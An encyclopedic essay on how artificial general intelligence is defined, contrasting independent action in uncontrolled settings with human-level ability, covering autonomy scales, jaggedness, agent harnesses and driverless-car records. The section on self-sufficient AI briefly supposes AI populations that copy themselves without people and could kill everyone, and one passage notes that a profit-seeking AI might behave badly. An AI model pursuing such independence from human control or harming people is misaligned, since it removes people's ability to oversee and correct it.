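# Minimal definitions of artificial general intelligence: independent action in uncontrolled settings versus full human-level ability

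## What a definition of AGI has to decide

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do many kinds of tasks. Narrow AI can do only one kind, such as reading zip codes or filtering spam. Several of the largest AI companies say they aim to build AGI, and experts disagree about whether it is decades away, a few years away or already here.

Much of that disagreement is about what the term means. Some definitions require only that a system act on its own, and recover from trouble, in settings that aren't fully controlled. Others require it to match people across the range of human mental abilities, or in most paid work. A system could meet one of these definitions and fall well short of another.

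### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term AGI is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland that warned of a new kind of arms race. Gubrud used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where a human mind would otherwise be needed. They did not have to be conscious, because what mattered was whether they could replace people. Machines that could run a mine, fly an airplane or plan a battle would let a country arm itself without waiting for tired or reluctant people.

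AI researchers got the term "artificial general intelligence" separately, around 2002, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI." Goertzel thought the title too edgy because narrow AI is real AI too, he told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence." Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the editors passed over the existing phrase "strong AI" because its opposite, "weak AI," seemed insulting to the makers of a chess program as good as Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. He also concedes that "general" is a poor fit, because every real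 system will be better at some problems than at others.

Springer published Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* in November 2006, with a 2007 copyright date. Its opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, describes a program that solves complex problems in a variety of domains and controls itself autonomously, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions." Gubrud had not required consciousness, so the two founding definitions differed on what a machine would need.

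Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), that the term "AGI" caught on among researchers who thought their colleagues had become too absorbed in single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone else's work, some of which later proved important.

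### The choices inside every definition

Defining AGI as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort, as Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. The word "general" is also ambiguous. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight meanings it has in machine learning, including variety of tasks, variety of goals, variety of data, and success on material the system did not see in training.

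A definition of AGI first has to specify which tasks count. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort definitions by whether they cover anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. Legg and Marcus Hutter chose the widest scope in 2007, when they defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Goldfeder and colleagues object that no machine with finite resources could do well in all of them. Most definitions in use cover only human tasks, and many cover only some of those. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could grease a car. Robots still struggled with laundry and doorknobs, and by Mitchell's account the common definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and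 then to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

Narrowing the definition in this way leaves out a lot. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, used event planning as an example. A planner can do nearly all of the job by video call, but will probably do it worse without ever having walked through the room.

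A definition must also say whether the system has to be able to do the tasks already or only be able to learn them. The AI researcher François Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. By that measure, a machine that had memorized the answers to every ordinary task would have shown very little intelligence.

Definitions of AGI usually compare machines with people, but "human-level" doesn't specify which people or what standard to use. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) lists what is missing: an agreed spread of tasks, an agreed way to combine abilities, and a fixed budget of time and computing. The choice of person alone can completely change the result. Most adults know almost no tax law, so a machine needs almost no ability to match the typical adult at it, but needs professional skill to match a tax lawyer. A definition based on the best human at each separate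 task sets a standard that no single person has ever met.

Goldfeder and colleagues go further and deny that people are general. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, is poor at chess by the standard of an ordinary chess program; he looks good because other people are worse. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has replied that a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis is describing what a brain could do in principle, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what it can do in a lifetime. Their objection is a stronger argument against the word "general" than against the thresholds, because one can ask whether a machine does what people do without believing that people can do everything.

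How good a system is and how broad it is are separate questions. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), the science writer George Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word), which were barely articulate but general. Because those models were general, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to their arrival. Anyone who also requires human-level skill will pick a later date, even if they agree with him about what the models could do.

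Definitions of AGI also differ on whether it must act independently. Pennachin and Goertzel's definition requires a system to control itself, and OpenAI's charter refers to "highly autonomous systems." Google DeepMind's 2023 *Levels of AGI* framework leaves autonomy out, as the writer Jasmine Sun notes in *agi (disambiguation)*, a history of the term. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) discusses whether AGI has to be "agentic," meaning that it pursues goals by acting, and describes proposals for systems that would only explain and predict. Such a system might explain things better than any living scientist but never act unprompted. It would not count as AGI under a definition that requires independent action.

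The surroundings in which a machine has to work get less attention. Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, suggested a test in which a machine goes into a random kitchen and makes coffee. Making coffee is easy, so the difficulty comes entirely from the kitchen, which nobody has prepared. Offices can present the same difficulty. Toner describes a colleague who manages grants by dealing with clumsy web portals, out-of-date guidance and people who have to be asked in the right way.

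A definition also has to specify whether one system must have all the abilities. A company could put a translator, a chess engine and a driving program behind a single interface, and the product would have a broad range of abilities even though each program was narrow. Gubrud imagined "armies" of copies working together on large problems, so a definition also has to specify whether it applies to each copy or to the whole group.

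The last choice is whether to define AGI by what a system can do or by its effects on the world. *Levels of AGI* does not require that a system have had any effect on the world. Holden Karnofsky's term "transformative AI" instead covers any AI that brings about a change as large as the industrial revolution, even if the AI lacks many human abilities. A model that its makers keep in the laboratory could meet a definition based on ability but not one based on effects.

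Aguilera Briones tested one claim against several families of definition to see how much these choices matter. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, it held only under the definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on psychological testing, learning efficiency or graded levels of capability, and it could not be settled under the economic ones without data on machines replacing workers. The individual verdicts deserve little weight, because one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the evidence is now old. The differences between the verdicts are harder to dismiss, because they follow from what each definition measures.

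### Jaggedness, and why the definitions came apart

For a long time, hardly anyone needed to make these choices. If machines had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, they would have met every definition of AGI at about the same time.

AI systems have improved unevenly. They are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that look no harder, a pattern called jaggedness. In *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick recounts how he and his co-authors coined "jagged frontier" in 2023, and gives the example of systems that are very good at hard mathematics but bad at fairly simple visual puzzles. Toner's talk has a similar example from 2024, when models that got about half of a set of PhD-level questions right had trouble telling whether two drawn lines crossed once or twice. Small changes to a problem can matter too. When Apple researchers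 added a useless detail to school arithmetic problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis in a basket were rather small, every model they tested did substantially worse, according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*.

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure how unevenly a model performs across tasks relative to people. For each task, they subtract the human average *μ* from the model's score *x* and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*, which gives *z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*. They cap *z* at, for example, 3 in either direction to limit the effect of any one extreme result. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the *z* scores, so it is zero for a model with the same *z* score on every task.

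They work through two Google models on two tests, a mathematics competition and a set of visual reasoning puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics (*z*) | Visual puzzles (*z*) | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Two tests are far too few to describe a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration. But in the first row, Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the human baseline on average and below it on its weakest score, so a definition has to decide which measure counts. Morris and colleagues favor the weakest score and treat generality as a "floor" that a system's stronger abilities rise above.

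The second row shows a gap closing, and some people expect all such gaps to close, perhaps once AI can do the research needed to fix its own weaknesses. Toner doubts that this will happen soon. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but much work can't be checked this way. Some jobs depend on knowledge that nobody can give the system as text, some involve opponents trying to make it fail, and some require physical work. Toner still thinks AI may end up better than people at most or all things; the argument is about the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them.

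In a 2026 essay, Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no single point at the center. When the best programs could only spot card fraud, people could use "AGI" to mean something much more capable without having to be more specific. Today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', which is how serious people could announce AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 while others put it a decade or more away. Toner would drop the word in favor of more specific milestones.

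The argument is convincing when "AGI" is used without a definition, but weaker against a definition whose choices are explicit, because we can still date when a system meets a particular test. Morris and colleagues also hold that uneven abilities don't invalidate the concept, provided people track both the weakest and the strongest ones.

### Model, agent and harness

Whether a system counts as AGI can also depend on whether the definition is applied to a model alone or to an agent. A model is the trained network. It takes in text or images and produces output, but it cannot open a file or look anything up by itself. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The harness passes the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request, such as to run a program or load a web page. The harness carries out the request,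 adds the result to the model's input, and repeats the process until the work is done or something stops it. An agent is a model and harness working together towards a goal.

A model can be much more capable with a harness than without one. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, handled complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. A harness with a calculator would have fixed this without changing the model. One speaker at the World Science Festival credited most of the progress of the past couple of years to harnesses, which are largely conventional program code, rather than to bigger models. Even if that overstates the contribution of harnesses, a test of the model alone can badly understate the abilities of the system people use.

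The comparison should also be fair to people, so an agent with a full set of tools should be compared with a person who has the same tools. Morris and colleagues compare unaided models with unaided people, and note that in practice both would use calculators and search engines.

When a definition requires independence, it is harder to decide whether the model or the harness deserves credit. If an agent recovers from an error by trying another approach, the model may have worked out that approach itself, or an engineer may have foreseen the error and written the recovery into the harness. Only in the first case has the agent coped with something new. In the second it has followed instructions, and the next unforeseen error may stop it. The two cases look the same from outside, so a test has to include problems that the engineers did not expect.

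### AI systems in December 2026

The strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. They work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, and more than a billion people use it. It has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including some that people had failed to solve for generations. Goertzel, who had been trying Astra, told Musser in September that it did nothing he could not do himself, only faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. That may be a fair description of his own work with it, but it is hard to extend to the results in mathematics.

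## What it means for an AI to act independently

An AI acts independently when it works towards a goal without a person guiding, correcting or rescuing it. Researchers usually call this autonomy. In robotics, the word means "the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period of time." *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) adapts this definition to software, defining an agent's autonomy as how far it is designed to run without its user's involvement.

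Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever or whatever makes the initial request, so the user can be another AI. For example, a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist program is that program's user. A program that constantly takes instructions from other programs could therefore have very little autonomy by this definition, even if the group as a whole needed no person. People's involvement is what matters for a definition of AGI, so it makes sense to consider the autonomy of the whole group.

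### Power, goals and independence

Independence, or autonomy, is different from agency, the power to change things. Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It has little agency because it can do very little, but it has a lot of autonomy if it works through large volumes of sums without supervision. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

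Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade a similar power, which they call efficacy. Their score runs from E.0 to E.5 and depends on how much an agent can change its environment and whether that environment is simulated, "mediated" or physical. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people who act on what it produces. An agent that can only observe scores E.0 in any environment. An agent with full control of a simulation scores E.3, as does one with slight influence over a physical environment.

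A system can also act independently toward a goal that someone else chose. A passenger picks a driverless taxi's destination, and the taxi can still get there without help. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade goals on a separate scale, and only its top level requires an agent to generate its own goals. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) includes this requirement in its definition of an autonomous agent, which senses its environment and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda." If AGI had to have its own agenda, a machine that did excellent work for years on whatever its owner assigned would not count. Having an agenda also would not make a system independent, since it could invent its own goals and still need an engineer to restart it every hour.

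### Three scales of autonomy

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) sorts three published scales of autonomy by what they describe. The scale in the *Levels of AGI* framework (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) describes the AI's role. Feng and colleagues' scale describes the user's role, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's describes how much of the work the AI does alone.

| Level | The AI's role | The user's role | What the AI does alone |
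|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; a person does everything | (no such level) | Nothing; it acts only as the person in charge dictates |
| 1 | Tool: automates minor steps under a person's full control | Operator: plans and directs the work, with help on request | One task; the rest happen under direct oversight |
| 2 | Consultant: does substantial work when a person calls on it | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over | A range of tasks, with a person ready to take control |
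| 3 | Collaborator: an equal partner in goals and tasks | Consultant: gives advice and preferences | Most tasks; a person has a say in the critical decisions |
| 4 | Expert: leads, while a person gives guidance or does some steps | Approver: signs off on actions and clears obstacles | Every task in certain circumstances, with a person overseeing the rest |
| 5 | Agent: fully autonomous | Observer: can only watch or shut it off | Every task, without oversight |

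The role names can mislead, because the "consultant" is the AI in one column and the user in the next.

Feng and colleagues illustrate their five levels with a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release. At Level 1, the user decides to start with published reports, and the agent suggests search terms and summarizes pages on request. At Level 2, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over. At Level 3, the agent does the work and asks which topics to explore further. The user can pause it and request changes but can't edit its output directly. At Level 4, the agent shows the user its plan without asking for comments and stops only for things like a login or approval of the report's format. At Level 5, the agent writes the whole report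 and changes its plan whenever something blocks it. The user can read the logs or press an emergency off-switch.

*Levels of AGI* also estimates how capable an AI must be to fill each role. Morris and colleagues thought an AI could probably work as a consultant with the level of general ability they attributed to ChatGPT in 2023, roughly that of an unskilled person. They expected full autonomy to require a general system as good as the top 1% of skilled adults. Ability "unlocks" a role, in their phrase, but people may still choose not to use AI in that role. For example, even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, some people will want to drive for pleasure, and learners will still need to take a driving test.

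Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their scale from one engineers use for driverless cars. Their scale mixes independence with breadth, since the first two levels differ partly in how many tasks the AI can do. They put AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, at Level 3 because it chose and played its moves without human oversight, even though it could do only one thing, which seems to fit Level 1.

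The scales also define full autonomy differently. In Feng and colleagues' version, the user cannot give the agent any input after the initial request. Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous AI can act without continuous oversight but will know when to consult people. This second definition fits ordinary usage better. An agent can stop to ask something only the user can answer and still be working independently, but not if it stops because it can't do the work. An architect, for example, might ask a client to choose between two designs but shouldn't have to ask how to draw a staircase.

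Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports why Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stopped by itself and why people interrupted it. The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 12% of stops were to request missing credentials or access. People most often interrupted it to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). The percentages are rough because Claude classified the cases. Even so, many of the interruptions were corrections, which count against the agent's independence. Most of its own stops detract little from that independence because they concerned the user's wishes or permission.

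### Permission and ability

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that designers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its ability. In their example, the model, tools, computer and request are the same at all five levels of autonomy. Designers can require a very capable agent to check with its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone if its job is simple enough.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings of real systems also show that one system can be more independent than another but less general. They gave Waymo's driverless taxis a 4 for autonomy and a 2 for generality. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model that they rated with its tools, a 3 for both.

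How independently Claude Code acts depends largely on what its users permit. By default, they must approve each of its actions, but they can turn this off. Anthropic found that new users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to new users being more likely to approve each action beforehand, while experienced users are more likely to let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, calls a person who must approve an action before it happens a "human-in-the-loop" and one who can step in to stop it a "human-on-the-loop."

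The longest stretches that Claude Code worked without stopping nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Growth was steady, even when Anthropic released better models, so the company concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. That is plausible, but users may also have been setting longer tasks, and working time is an imperfect measure because a better model can finish the same job sooner.

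An AI can also have permission to do more on its own than it is able to do. The AI Agent Index (2025), a survey of 30 prominent agents, rated agents that operate a web browser at Level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale. Agents for businesses were at Level 1 or 2 during design and Level 3 to 5 once deployed.

A designer can make an agent less independent by requiring human approval for its actions, but removing that requirement doesn't enable an agent that keeps failing to work without help. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, such an agent would still be highly autonomous, because its designers meant it to run without anyone involved. A definition of AGI based on independence must also require that the agent get the work done when nobody helps.

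The test that Feng and colleagues propose comes closer to this. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. An agent that reaches a chosen success rate is rated Level 5. Otherwise, the evaluator adds help in stages, first approvals and then advice, until the agent succeeds, and the kind of help it needed sets its level. This is useful, but it no longer separates autonomy from ability. An agent may fail the first round because its designers made it wait for approval or because it can't complete the tasks, and the result would be the same. An evaluator interested in AGI would want to turn off any compulsory approvals before starting.

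### A ladder of independence

These scales describe how closely people are involved in a piece of work, but not how long the AI can keep working or who keeps it running. To cover those, it helps to divide independence into levels, each of which removes another kind of help.

At the lowest level of independence, an AI finishes one task without supervision, but a person still chooses the task, starts the system, checks the result and pays for the computing. AlphaGo, for example, chose its moves without help, but people started and ended its games, dealt with technical problems and made sure that it followed tournament rules.

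The next step is running continuously, with no person to start each job or restart the system after a fault. This requires far more reliability. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting through any one day without needing a person, and each day is independent, its chance of lasting 100 days is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and its chance of lasting a year is 0.99³⁶⁵, or under 3%. For an even chance of lasting the year, it would need about 99.8% a day. Days are not independent in practice, because one mistake can cause others, but an agent that looks dependable on single tasks may still need help often.

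An agent can also do without a sponsor if it earns at least as much as it spends on computing and everything else it uses. Morris and colleagues discuss a harder test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which an AI is given $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million over several months. They see the complex, real-world task as a strength of the test, but warn that an AI aiming only at profit might behave badly.

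Earning money is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. An agent with an income can hire people to fix its mistakes, which restores the human help that the lower rungs exclude. It also still depends on its customers, the data center's staff and the power company. A very small amount of human involvement can also determine whether an agent passes. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that makes money alone with one that makes money once its user clicks to approve. Only the first would pass a strict test, though the two are about equally capable and, as Feng and colleagues point out, about equally risky.

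### Needing no people at all

At the highest level of independence, an AI could carry on without humans. In a post on X reported by Coinlive, Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, defined AGI as AI that could keep civilization going by itself if all humans suddenly disappeared and it had robot bodies. He admitted that this would be very hard to measure, but thought it captured the difference many people feel between the AI they are used to, a tool that always needs human input, and AGI, a self-sufficient form of life. He defined superintelligence separately, as the point at which people working alongside AI no longer add anything, as has happened in chess.

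Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, proposed a similar milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She calls it "self-sufficient AI," meaning a population of AI systems together with their chips, their power supply, the industry that makes both, and the robots that build and maintain it all. The population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human died.

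Just to stay switched on, the AIs would have to use robots to repair and eventually replace power plants, buildings and chips as they wore out. They might make their first extra copies by shrinking their software to fit more of it on the same machines, but after that they would need more hardware. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips, then construct buildings to hold the chips and new power sources to run them. The AIs would also have to find substitutes as materials ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their factories, and perhaps prepare for geomagnetic storms, disturbances from the sun that can damage power grids. Cotra expects all this to take science well beyond what people know now.

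Buterin's thought experiment gives the AI robot bodies, so it tests only ability. Cotra's milestone also depends on what people have already built and handed over to AI. If AI could run every power plant but people still did the repairs, the AI population would not be self-sufficient, however capable it was. Morris and colleagues judge a system only by what it can do. They reject definitions that depend on deployment because laws, ethics or public opinion might keep a capable system out of use.

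Cotra calls the dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug." She expects AI companies, chip factories and the makers of factory equipment to race to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would hold the AI industry back by more than a couple of years. Someone who expects a much longer delay disagrees with her about the future, and a good forecasting question should reveal that disagreement. The milestone is also tied to the danger she studies, because AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too.

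Both positions make sense because they answer different questions. Cotra wants to forecast what AI could do to the world, which depends partly on how many robots exist. Morris and colleagues have the better rule for deciding whether a system is AGI, since otherwise a system could fail to qualify just because there were too few robots. Cotra doesn't offer her milestone as a definition of AGI, a term she tries to avoid.

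In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when the milestone will arrive. Lee doubts that robots will soon match human hands or run for long without repairs. He also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have good commercial reasons to train AI on that knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out much of it by trial and error. She also suspects that robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do.

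Cotra and Lee also discuss weaker versions of the milestone, defined by how many people the AIs would still need. Cotra guesses that the figure today is tens of millions, though she knows of no proper count and would like someone to make one. She asks whether it could fall to about a thousand unskilled workers who wear head-mounted cameras and take directions from AI through earpieces. Lee thinks it would take far more, because the work is spread around the world and a mine in Chile, for example, needs workers on site.

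Cotra calls her definition "a minimal threshold," but it is minimal only in that the AIs must be able to copy themselves and don't have to design better successors, though she thinks they would. She told Lee that it would be "a pretty late milestone." It requires far more than working without guidance, correction or rescue. A freelance translator works independently but buys electricity from a power company and a laptop from a shop. No single person could make a laptop starting from quartz, and people don't regard that as a lack of intelligence. An AI could run a business for years, handling every theft, flood and lawsuit by itself, and still fail Cotra's test if people were repairing the power lines.

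### Independence without intelligence

A thermostat can keep a room at a chosen temperature for years with nobody watching, so a definition of AGI must require more than independence. A thermostat counts as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition, although they put it at the bottom of the range, with one or two senses, a single action and an "absurdly simple" control structure. Their definition excludes many ordinary programs. A payroll program, for example, reads a list of hours and prints checks, but the checks don't affect what it reads next, whereas a thermostat warms the air it measures.

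Surviving without people doesn't require intelligence either, since bacteria would carry on if we disappeared. Cotra imagines that self-sufficient AI might eventually run on microscopic machines that, like bacteria, copy themselves within hours. Self-sufficiency would be an achievement for AI because today's AI depends on chip factories and power plants, and keeping those running requires solving many different problems.

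A short script that copies a company's files to a second disk every night, and deletes the oldest copies to make room, might run for ten years after its author has left. It works unsupervised and continuously, which are two levels of independence, and it may do better on both than an advanced AI agent that needs correcting several times a day. But it works only while the disks and folders stay as its author expected. If someone renames the main folder, the script may stop, or it may keep making empty backups and deleting old ones until no good copy is left.

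## What it means to cope with an uncontrolled environment

A backup script that fails when someone renames a folder is independent, but only in surroundings its author foresaw. In a closed test, the designers have fixed every possibility, so nothing unforeseen can happen. Chess is closed because its rules determine every legal move. A machine that excels in a closed setting may be unable to cope outside it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him, would be useless until people reworked it.

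A bounded operating domain still leaves some things to chance. Driverless car engineers use the term "operational design domain" for when and where a feature is meant to work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives freeway traffic jams and a particular neighborhood in good weather as examples. AVSC, an automated vehicle safety consortium, covers weather, road surfaces, infrastructure, road users, roadside objects and connectivity in its guide to describing a domain.

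In an open environment, nobody has listed the problems that may come up, and patterns that held in the past may stop holding.

A bounded domain can still contain unexpected events. A self-driving car limited to one neighborhood in good weather may encounter a mattress in the road, a parade or a child chasing a dog. The neighborhood is a partly uncontrolled environment because the car's makers have neither fully arranged it nor listed everything that can happen there.

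### Driverless cars

SAE International (2021), an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Features at Levels 3 and 4 can drive "under limited conditions" and won't operate unless all of those conditions are met. At Level 3 a person must take over when the car asks, and at Level 4 nobody has to. A Level 5 feature can drive under all conditions, though Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* narrows this to "all driver-manageable on-road conditions." Under that wording, a Level 5 car could presumably stop in a blizzard that a human couldn't drive through either. Neither Level 4 nor Level 5 needs a human driver, so they differ only in the surroundings they can cope with.

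Waymo's robotaxis operate at Level 4. Through June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
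| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The company publishes these figures itself, but it takes its crash counts from reports that federal regulators require, and anyone can download the data. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers but exclude freeways, and none of these cities gets much snow. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used a different measure, crashes serious enough to report to the police, and found a rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles.

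No engineer could have listed everything the cars met in that distance, so the record is good evidence that a machine with one skill can cope with ordinary city streets. The cars have had more trouble with floods and roadworks. In April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio drove into standing water and a current swept it into a creek, according to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, the software could slow down for standing water and then drive in anyway. SFist suspects that engineers had overcorrected, because earlier versions sometimes stopped in traffic over small puddles. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get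 stuck* (2026) reports that in November several cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and the company paused service there.

Waymo also stopped freeway rides in May 2026, after its cars drove into closed work zones, and resumed them later in the year. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. None caused a collision or an injury, according to the company. On November 6, a Waymo also tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California barred the cars from its freeways on November 11, and Waymo then withdrew them from freeways everywhere. Even before the ban, Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

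Each time, people dealt with the problem, at least at first, by shrinking the domain. That is a sensible way to run a taxi service, but it was people who adapted. A success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing the domain, because a company can often raise the rate by refusing harder trips.

### Scoring the surroundings

A scheme from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rates the difficulty of a machine's surroundings separately from its independence. In *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) rate a robot or driverless vehicle on three axes: the complexity of its mission, the complexity of its environment, and how little it needs people. They note that a washing machine needs nobody during a wash cycle but isn't highly autonomous, so independence from people is not enough on its own.

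Mission complexity includes the number of subtasks, the precision required and how much the plan may have to change during the mission. Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, light and moving obstacles. Independence depends partly on how much of the mission time a person spends intervening and how much of the plan a person wrote beforehand.

Huang and colleagues propose measuring an environment by its "solution ratio," the number of choices open to a robot divided by the number that would serve its mission. On miles of flat, empty field, every direction works, so the ratio is 1. At a junction where only one of four exits leads to the destination, it is 4. If no choice would work, the ratio is infinite. A railway and a tunnel through rubble both score 1, though the tunnel may be far harder to get through, so Huang and colleagues also rate how difficult the right choice is to carry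 out.

How difficult an environment is also depends on the machine. A large vehicle can cross a ditch that would stop a small one, but not a narrow bridge that the small one can cross. The NIST group discussed whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a robot that needs no operator. They tentatively answered that the two might get the same number for independence, but that the number would mean little unless the mission and environment were also specified.

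Under this scheme, the backup script scores well only on independence. A Waymo taxi scores well on independence and fairly well on environment, but it has only one kind of mission. Huang and colleagues doubt that a single average of the three scores would be informative. In a definition of AGI, an average could also let a high score for independence make up for a trivial mission, so setting a minimum on each axis would be better.

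The surroundings of software agents have to be described differently. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, grade an agent's environment as constrained if it has limits on internet access, memory and computing, protected if it runs in a sealed-off container, and unconstrained if the agent can reach both the internet and the computer it runs on. Of the ten applications whose code they inspected, seven were unconstrained. The grade describes what an agent can affect, which is useful for judging risk, but it doesn't measure how hard the surroundings are to deal with. For example, an agent with full internet access might only ever check one weather page.

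### Defining intelligence by its surroundings

Some researchers define intelligence as the ability to deal with surroundings that a system doesn't fully know. James Albus of NIST defined it as the ability "to act appropriately in an uncertain environment," which Legg and Hutter (2007) quote in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*.

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks turned a similar idea into a list of requirements for the "Creatures" he wanted to build, fully autonomous machines that share the everyday world with people. A Creature must respond suitably, and in time, to changes around it. Small changes in the world must not make its behavior collapse, and its abilities should decline only gradually as its surroundings become stranger. It must have several goals and switch between them as circumstances change, so that it can take advantage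 of good luck. It must also do something purposeful in the world.

Nothing on the list requires language or human-level ability. Brooks thought that most of evolutionary history had gone into developing perception and movement, and that reasoning would be fairly simple once those were in place. He was right that perception and movement are hard, but AI systems could prove theorems before they could reliably tidy a house. His requirement of gradual decline is still useful because people can test it by making a machine's surroundings steadily stranger and seeing whether its performance drops gradually or suddenly.

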